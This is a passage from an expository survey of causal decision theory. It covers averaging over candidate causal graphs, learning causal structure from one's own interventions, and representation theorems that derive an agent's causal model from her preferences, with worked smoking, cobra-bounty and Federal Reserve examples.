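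He proves that averaging is optimal, both for a given set of data and on average over repeated sets, if the agent's prior probabilities match the process that determines which graph is true. The result for a given set of data follows almost directly from defining averaging as the method that minimizes expected loss. If her probabilities are badly calibrated, selecting one graph may work better.

Kaptein gives another case in which he thinks averaging could fail. An action has to be strong enough to reach some threshold, and the two graphs imply effects in opposite directions. An agent who averages the best action under each graph may end up doing almost nothing, which fails under both. But this problem comes from averaging the *actions*. An agent who averages the *losses*, as in Kaptein's definition, would see that doing nothing is sure to fail and would choose something else.

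Kaptein tested the methods in 6,400 simulations with two continuous variables, each equally likely to cause the other. The samples had between 10 and 500 observations. He used two statistical methods to estimate the direction of causation from repeated resamples of the data, and took the share of resamples that favoured a direction as its probability.

| Average reduction in loss from averaging | Additive noise method | Regression method |
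|---|---|---|
| All simulations | 0.144 | 0.062 |
| Large effects | 0.151 | 0.100 |
| Small effects | 0.137 | 0.023 |
| Low cost of intervening | 0.186 | 0.083 |
| High cost of intervening | 0.103 | 0.041 |

The overall average was 0.103, and the advantage was smaller in larger samples, where the direction was easier to determine. But the scoring rule probably exaggerates the advantage. Kaptein reduces the ideal action to allow for its cost, then counts the cost again when he calculates the loss. Suppose the ideal action is 1 and the cost is at its high setting, 0.9. An agent who selects the correct graph and does exactly 1 loses 0.9. If she gives that graph a probability of 0.7 and does only 0.7, she loses less, 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.9 × 0.7² = 0.486, even though her action falls short of the ideal.

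The simulations relied on curved relationships or uneven noise to reveal the direction of causation. According to Kaptein, no method works well when the possible cause is a yes-or-no variable, as smoking is in the running example. Problems with more variables also have far too many graphs to average over. Three variables allow 25 graphs without cycles, and five allow 29,281.

### Learning from one's own interventions

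An agent who faces the same decision repeatedly can use the results to improve her causal beliefs. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) consider an agent who assigns probabilities to structural causal models, intervenes, and observes some of the results. She multiplies her credence in each model by the probability of her observations under that model, then rescales her credences so that they sum to 1.

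In the smoking case, the two graphs predict cancer rates of 20% and 11% among people whom an intervention makes smoke. If a lottery made 100 people smoke and 20 of them got cancer, her credence that smoking causes cancer would rise from 0.5 to about 0.97. If instead she herself intervened to smoke and got cancer, it would rise only to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.11) = 0.65.

In this model, only the results of an intervention are evidence about the causal structure. The agent learns nothing from her choice to intervene, so the difficulty with the advertisements cannot arise.

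Since she will choose again, she also values information. The value of an act is its expected utility now plus the discounted value of her future choices, assuming that she updates on what she observes and then chooses as well as she can. She may therefore accept lower expected utility now to find out which model is right.

Halpern and colleagues define a *steady state* as one in which an agent's best act produces results that leave her beliefs unchanged, so she keeps repeating it. If the results of her acts don't depend on chance and she has not ruled out the true model, she will reach a steady state, because each change in her beliefs rules out at least one of finitely many models. But her beliefs in that state may still be false.

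In their example, an invented tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes the sun will not rise otherwise. The sun rises each morning, as the tribe expects. The tribe could discover its mistake by skipping the ritual once, but it is certain of its model and sees no point in trying.

Another example is the story of a colonial governor in India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects the snake population to fall from 1 to 0 on the model's scale, giving him a utility of −1, compared with −2 without the bounty. Instead, people breed snakes for the money, some escape, and the population rises to 2, giving him a utility of −5.

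The governor cannot update in the ordinary way, because he had given no credence to any model that could explain the increase. Halpern and colleagues therefore give each agent fallback beliefs for observations the agent had assigned zero probability. With these beliefs, the governor adopts the correct model and withdraws the bounty. This describes his change of mind but does not explain how he thought of snake-breeding, since the modeller, not the governor, supplies the fallback beliefs.

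If chance plays a part, an agent may never settle on one option. Suppose that she can repeatedly choose left or right, and that each actually pays off half the time. She considers only two models, one in which right pays off 75% of the time and left 50%, and one with these figures reversed. If she chooses right ten times and wins five, the odds shift by a factor of about 4 in favour of the model on which left is better. She eventually switches to left, but it also pays off only half the time, so the evidence starts to favour the other model and she goes on switching forever.

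### Missing variables and rival formalisms

Stern suggests that an ideally rational agent would include every variable she thinks *might* be a common cause and divide her credence between graphs in which it is one and graphs in which it isn't. This does not help with variables she has never thought of. Huang, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Bayesian Optimization*, survey methods that use causal graphs to choose a series of experiments. When they gave the methods a wrong graph or left out a variable, the ranking sometimes changed substantially.

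An agent can still allow for having missed something. Halpern and colleagues describe someone who gives each act a probability ξ of producing a result she cannot explain, and guesses the value, v*, of discovering it. The act's value is then ξ × v* plus (1 − ξ) times its ordinary value.

Suppose that the tribe assigns a value of 9 to each morning with the ritual and discounts each further day by 10%, so performing it forever is worth 90. Skipping it once and then resuming is worth 0 + 0.9 × 90 = 81 if the sun behaves as they expect. If they think that a discovery would be worth 100 and that the ritual itself will never surprise them, they should skip it once if the probability that skipping it leads to a surprise is above 9/19, or about 47%. It is hard to see what evidence could support a particular value for ξ or v*.

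Sometimes the agent can do without such estimates. Suppose the smoker reserves a credence of 0.1 for graphs she hasn't thought of and divides the rest equally between the two she has. Smoking is ahead by 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 on the known graphs. Abstaining would have to be more than 9 better than smoking on the unknown graphs to reverse the decision. It is only 8 better on the known graph where smoking causes cancer.

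She may also be unsure which formalism to use. If she accepts CDT, this doesn't matter in the ordinary smoking case, because Skyrms's formula, suitable forms of imaging and Pearl's interventions all give the same values. When the formalisms give different values, she might try averaging them, as she does with the values from different graphs.

Suzie's bet shows the danger of doing so. If she holds the distant past fixed and allows small miracles, raising her hand is $9 better than lowering it. Under Selective CDT, lowering it is $2 better. If she averages the two, she will raise her hand whenever her credence in the first approach is above 2/11, even if she is certain that raising it will lose her $1. The first approach has more influence on the average because the difference in value between the acts is larger under it.

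Averaging over formalisms also raises again the question of whether to use present credences or credences conditional on each act. Suzie has to choose between them when weighting the formalisms if her inclination to raise her hand is evidence about which formalism is right. Neither observation nor experiment can settle that choice, whereas experiments can help to determine whether smoking causes cancer.

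## Deriving a causal model from preferences, from 2018

Most causal decision theorists use the notion of influence and leave others to analyse it. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) suggests an alternative. Savage derived an agent's probabilities from her preferences. For instance, if she would rather win $100 if it rains than $100 if it stays dry, she must think rain more likely. His representation theorem shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms determine her probabilities. Joyce's theorem for CDT left open what an agent should hold fixed when she supposes an act. Later work tries to derive her causal beliefs from her preferences too.

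### Causes relative to decisions

*Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995), a precursor to the 2018 derivation, defined "cause" in Savage's terms. An agent chooses an act, and the act and the state of the world together determine every consequence. For example, someone deciding whether to smoke could be in any of four states: she would get cancer only if she smoked, only if she abstained, in either case, or in neither.

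A variable X is *unresponsive* to a decision if, in each state the agent thinks possible, X has the same value whichever act she chooses. It is unresponsive "in states limited by" Y if, for every possible state S and any two acts a and b:

if Y(S, a) = Y(S, b), then X(S, a) = X(S, b)

A set of causes of X, with respect to the available decisions, is a minimal set of other variables that makes X unresponsive in this sense.

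In the lesion case, the agent thinks that she would get cancer whatever she decided, or would avoid it whatever she decided. Cancer is therefore unresponsive to her decision and has no causes with respect to it. Even the lesion is not a cause with respect to her decision, because nothing she can decide would change it. If surgeons could remove the lesion, it would become a cause of cancer with respect to the decision whether to operate.

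In Heckerman and Shachter's own example, someone believes that altering an embryo's chromosomes would change its later risk of breast cancer by changing its sex, but that a sex-change operation at birth would not affect the risk. For this person, sex is a cause of breast cancer if the available decision is whether to alter the chromosomes, but not if it is whether to operate. Even the direction of causation can depend on the decision. You can either put weights on the movable lid of a gas cylinder, which makes pressure a cause of volume, or clamp the lid at a chosen height, which makes volume a cause of pressure, but you cannot do both at once.

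Pearl takes interventions as basic. Heckerman and Shachter object that we need causal knowledge to recognize one. Suppose you give someone a large sum of money and tell her it is stolen. If she doesn't care where it came from, you have intervened on how wealthy she feels, and any change in her happiness comes from that. If she does care, you have also affected her happiness directly, so you haven't intervened on how wealthy she feels. Heckerman and Shachter define an intervention on X as a decision that X responds to and that affects other variables only through X.

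Pearl's structural equations then follow as a special case if every variable has its own intervention, there are no other decisions, and the graph shows each variable's causes. If the graph has an arrow from smoking to cancer, the background factor for cancer is whichever of the four states is true.

The definition assumes that each state determines what would happen under acts the agent does not perform. The untossed coin made the same assumption awkward for Gibbard and Harper. Heckerman and Shachter acknowledge assuming that people can answer questions about such acts, and report that decision makers do so comfortably. You could not work out the answers from an agent's probabilities alone. If you bet on a fair coin, your chance of winning is one half whether you choose heads or tails, yet in each state your choice determines whether you win.

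### A unique graph from bets

Heckerman and Shachter ask an agent directly what responds to her decisions. In *Causality*, posted in 2018 and revised in 2020, Schenone (2017) infers this from her choices. His agent first chooses a *policy*, which fixes the values of some variables and leaves the others to nature, and then chooses a bet on those others.

Suppose she believes in the lesion, and will pay for a $1 ticket in proportion to her probability of winning. This is what she would pay for a ticket that wins if a particular person gets cancer:

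| What the policy fixes | Person smokes | Person abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (she gets a refund if the person does otherwise) | 20 cents | 2 cents |
| Smoking or abstaining | 11 cents | 11 cents |
| The same, with the lesion present | 21 cents | 21 cents |
| The same, with the lesion absent | 1 cent | 1 cent |

In Schenone's definition, X directly causes Y if, once a policy has fixed every other variable, fixing X can change how the agent bets on Y. Once the lesion is fixed, fixing smoking does not change the price of a bet on cancer, so smoking does not cause cancer. The lesion does cause cancer, because fixing it when smoking is already fixed changes the price from 11 cents to either 21 cents or 1 cent.

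Schenone assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility under every policy, that policies do not change how she values money, and that she gives some probability to every combination of values. He also assumes that the model leaves out no common causes. Once a policy has fixed everything else, observing a cause should then affect bets on its effect in the same way as setting it. Three axioms connect her bets with her causal beliefs:

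- Causes do not form cycles.
- However many of Y's direct causes the agent has observed or fixed, she would pay something to learn about the rest before betting on Y.
- If neither X nor Y directly causes the other, an agent who knows the direct causes of both would pay nothing to learn X before betting on Y.

Schenone proves that, given his assumptions, these axioms hold exactly when a causal graph represents the agent's beliefs under every policy, and that only one graph does. The idea of the proof is as follows:

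1. Draw an arrow from X to Y whenever X directly causes Y. Since there are no cycles, we can list causes before their effects.
2. Write the probability of any combination of values as a product, with one factor for each variable given everything earlier in the list.
3. Because unlinked variables are independent given their direct causes, each factor needs to mention only the direct causes.
4. Because every direct cause is worth knowing, no factor can leave one out.
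5. The bets also settle the direction of each arrow. Observing the lesion and giving someone the lesion both make smoking 95% likely. Observing that someone smokes makes the lesion 95% likely, but making her smoke leaves it at 50%. The arrow must therefore run from the lesion to smoking.

The 2020 version states the axiom about unlinked variables too strongly. It allows the agent to know the values of any further variables, even a common effect of X and Y. But learning a common effect can make independent variables dependent, so ordinary graphs would violate the axiom. For the theorem, it is enough to allow further variables that neither X nor Y influences.

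The graph alone does not guarantee that the agent's expectations about interventions will match Pearl's formula, the truncated factorisation. Suppose she thinks that taking part in any experiment is stressful, and that the stress raises the cancer rate among people with the lesion from 21% to 30%. Her bets still fit the lesion graph. But she expects 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 1% = 15.5% of people to get cancer if an experimenter makes them smoke, whereas the formula gives 11%.

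Schenone excludes such beliefs with a fourth axiom. Once the agent knows the values of all of Y's direct causes, her bets on Y must not depend on which of these values she observed and which a policy fixed. Her bets also must not depend on whether the policy fixed any other variables. With this axiom, her beliefs under each policy match the probabilities given by Pearl's do-operator, and she can calculate them from her ordinary probabilities and the graph. Schenone concludes that the do-operator involves a stronger notion of causation than the graph does.

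### Structural equations from preferences

*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont 2024), published the same year as *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, does not use separate bets. Its agent cares directly about the results of interventions and ranks the interventions themselves, including conditional ones such as "if growth is high, raise the interest rate; otherwise lower it".

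If her ranking satisfies their axioms, there is a set of structural equations, a probability for each setting u of the background factors, and a utility for each outcome, such that she ranks interventions by

EU(A) = Σ P(u) × U(outcome of A in u)

Halpern and Piermont use an agent's indifference between interventions to find out what she believes an intervention would do. If she thinks that setting X to x would make Y equal y, she should be indifferent between setting X to x alone and setting both X to x and Y to y.

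Take an agent who smokes and has cancer, with the usual utilities of 10 for smoking and −100 for cancer. She ranks interventions that would change her situation:

| Intervention | Utility if she would have stayed well without smoking | Utility if she would have got cancer anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Make her abstain | 0 | −100 |
| Make her abstain and keep her well | 0 | 0 |
| Make her abstain and give her cancer | −100 | −100 |

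If she is indifferent between "make her abstain" and "make her abstain and keep her well", she believes abstaining would have prevented the cancer, so her model must include an arrow from smoking to cancer. If she is instead indifferent between "make her abstain" and "make her abstain and give her cancer", she believes smoking made no difference.

The method can also reveal an influence that exists only in some circumstances. In Halpern and Piermont's main example, the US Federal Reserve gains 2 units of utility if employment is high and loses 1 if inflation is high. A high interest rate keeps inflation low, but reduces employment if growth is low, so it is worth 2 with high growth and 0 with low growth. A low rate is worth 1 either way, because employment and inflation are both high. The Fed prefers the high rate if its credence in high growth is above one half.

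When growth is low, it is indifferent between setting a high rate and doing so while also forcing employment down, since both are worth 0. It would prefer to set a high rate while keeping employment up, which is worth 2. These preferences show that it expects the high rate to reduce employment. When growth is high, it is indifferent between setting a high rate and doing so while keeping employment up, so it expects no reduction.

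One of the axioms yields the probabilities and utilities. The others require that:

- for each setting of the background factors, the agent takes only one complete description of the world seriously;
- every intervention gives each remaining variable some value;
- setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing;
- influences do not form cycles.

To prove the theorem, Halpern and Piermont use the agent's preferences to rank situations by closeness, as Lewis ranked worlds. They then convert the ranking into equations, using Halpern's earlier result that the two kinds of model correspond.

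Her preferences may fit more than one model. Suppose she thinks tar in the lungs is harmless and does not care whether she has any. She is then indifferent between smoking, smoking with tar and smoking without it, so we cannot tell from her preferences whether she believes smoking produces tar. In the circumstances she thinks possible, the model is unique exactly when only one value of each variable passes the indifference test after each intervention.

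Halpern and Piermont call an agent *causally sophisticated* if some causal model can explain her preferences in this way, and they propose this as a benchmark of rationality. Whether an agent meets the benchmark depends on how we describe her options. A contented smoker who would resent being made to smoke seems to violate the axiom that setting a variable to its actual value changes nothing. Her resentment isn't irrational, and a modeller can accommodate it by treating the offer as an intervention on two variables, smoking and being forced. But if modellers may redescribe the options whenever an agent fails the test, they can excuse many failures.

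The agent must also be certain of the equations. Halpern and Piermont allow for doubt by adding a background variable that switches an influence on or off. In the smoking case, it would be 1 if tobacco causes cancer and 0 if a lesion does, so the agent's uncertainty about the graph would become uncertainty about this variable. This is not possible if the set of variables is fixed in advance. Halpern and Piermont think that dropping the axiom that allows only one description of the world for each setting would solve the problem, but they have not proved it. Their later work with Vierø on revising causal beliefs after acting assigns probabilities to models.

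### Inferring the graph from ordinary choices

*Subjective Causality in Choice* (Ellis and Thysen, 2021) models an agent who has only observational data and uses a causal graph to decide which correlations to trust. Two agents who see the same statistics on smoking may therefore expect different risks from it, depending on whether they adjust for a lesion. The agent chooses partly at random, and an analyst can work out her graph from how often she chooses each option. Her choices reveal which chains of causes she follows and which common causes she adjusts for. If her choices also determine what data she sees, they can affect her beliefs about causation, which then affect her choices.

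According to Halpern and Piermont, Schenone (as well as Ellis and Thysen) defines causation by a lack of conditional independence. Alexander and Gilboa (2023), in a paper also called *Subjective Causality*, start from explanation instead. They suggest that people feel that x caused y only if x explains y, for example by reducing y's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of y. This is only a necessary condition, and CDT needs more, because a list of who smokes could shorten the description of who gets cancer even if a lesion, not smoking, caused the cancer.

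*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a review, reports how much an analyst can learn from an agent's partly random choices made with a single set of data. The analysis assumes that the analyst knows the agent's utilities, that the odds of her choosing one act over another grow exponentially with its advantage, and that any two causes of the same variable in her graph have an arrow between them. Her choices then identify the graph, except that they cannot distinguish between graphs that are "prediction-equivalent". The review also describes research that asks people directly for their probabilities under every intervention. It raises the question of how far the results of either method reflect people's beliefs and how far they are artefacts of the method.

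### Whether causation is defined or assumed

Schenone argues that Pearl never defines causation, whereas his own theory defines it in terms of choices. His agent never has to say what causes what, but to choose between policies, she has to understand what it means to fix smoking and leave cancer to nature. As in the problem of the stolen money, if an experimenter made people smoke by threatening them, the agent would need to know whether the threats could make them ill in some other way.

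The circularity is limited because the agent needs causal beliefs about the experimenter's method but need not already know whether smoking causes cancer. The theorems therefore derive some causal beliefs from preferences together with other causal beliefs. An analyst must also decide which actions were interventions before seeing the results, since Jørgensen and colleagues showed that deciding afterwards could let any model that fits the observational data avoid refutation.

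Halpern and Piermont's equations must determine the result of every intervention, so they also have to assume, for example, that some background factor settles how a coin would have landed if nobody tosses it. Schenone avoids this assumption by using only probabilities under each policy, but he needs preferences about many policies. With three yes-or-no variables there are 3³ = 27, since a policy can set each variable to either value or leave it alone. With twenty there are about 3.5 billion, most of which nobody could carry out. Schenone replies that his "decision maker" is an econometric model, so it doesn't matter whether people could form or follow such preferences. That is reasonable for econometrics but less helpful for a theory that is supposed to advise people.

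The theorems also do not settle the dispute between CDT and EDT. In Newcomb's problem, an agent might pay 99 cents for a ticket that wins $1 if the opaque box is full and is refunded if she takes both boxes. She might pay only 50 cents for the same ticket if a policy makes her take one box. Schenone's axioms allow both prices. When choosing, a follower of EDT uses the 99% probability that the box is full and a follower of CDT uses the 50% probability, and the axioms do not determine which she should use.

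Halpern and Piermont avoid the dispute by treating every option as an intervention. An analyst who made the same assumption about ordinary choices could misread them. A follower of EDT who believes in the lesion and a follower of CDT who believes that tobacco causes cancer both value smoking at −10 and abstaining at −2. If the analyst assumed that both were following CDT, she would attribute to both a causal model with an arrow from smoking to cancer, although the follower of EDT does not believe that smoking causes cancer.

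### Coherent agents with false causal beliefs

An agent can satisfy every axiom and still be wrong about what causes what. The tribe that performs a ritual to make the sun rise can have coherent preferences, and Halpern and Piermont's method would recover its false model. Two smokers can both be causally sophisticated even if one believes that tobacco causes cancer and the other believes that a lesion does. The axioms constrain how causal beliefs fit together with preferences, as Savage's axioms do for probabilities, but neither set of axioms requires those beliefs to fit the evidence.

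A theorem by Richens and Everitt does connect causal beliefs with the truth. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it as a way to infer an AI agent's model of the world from its behaviour. The theorem concerns an agent that adapts its choices to a wide range of local interventions on its environment. The agent's *regret* is the amount by which its results fall short of the best possible. Under certain regularity conditions, and with rare exceptions, if the agent's regret is always low, its behaviour determines an approximately correct causal model of everything relevant to its utility. If its regret is always zero, its behaviour determines the model's graph and probabilities exactly.

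This theorem requires an agent to have low regret, not just coherent preferences. The tribe performs a useless ritual every morning, so its regret is above zero even without any interventions. But a smoker who has not decided which graph to believe cannot use low regret as a guide, because she cannot work out the regret of each choice without knowing which graph is right. She needs evidence from outside her preferences, such as measurements of tar in other people's lungs or the results of an experiment.
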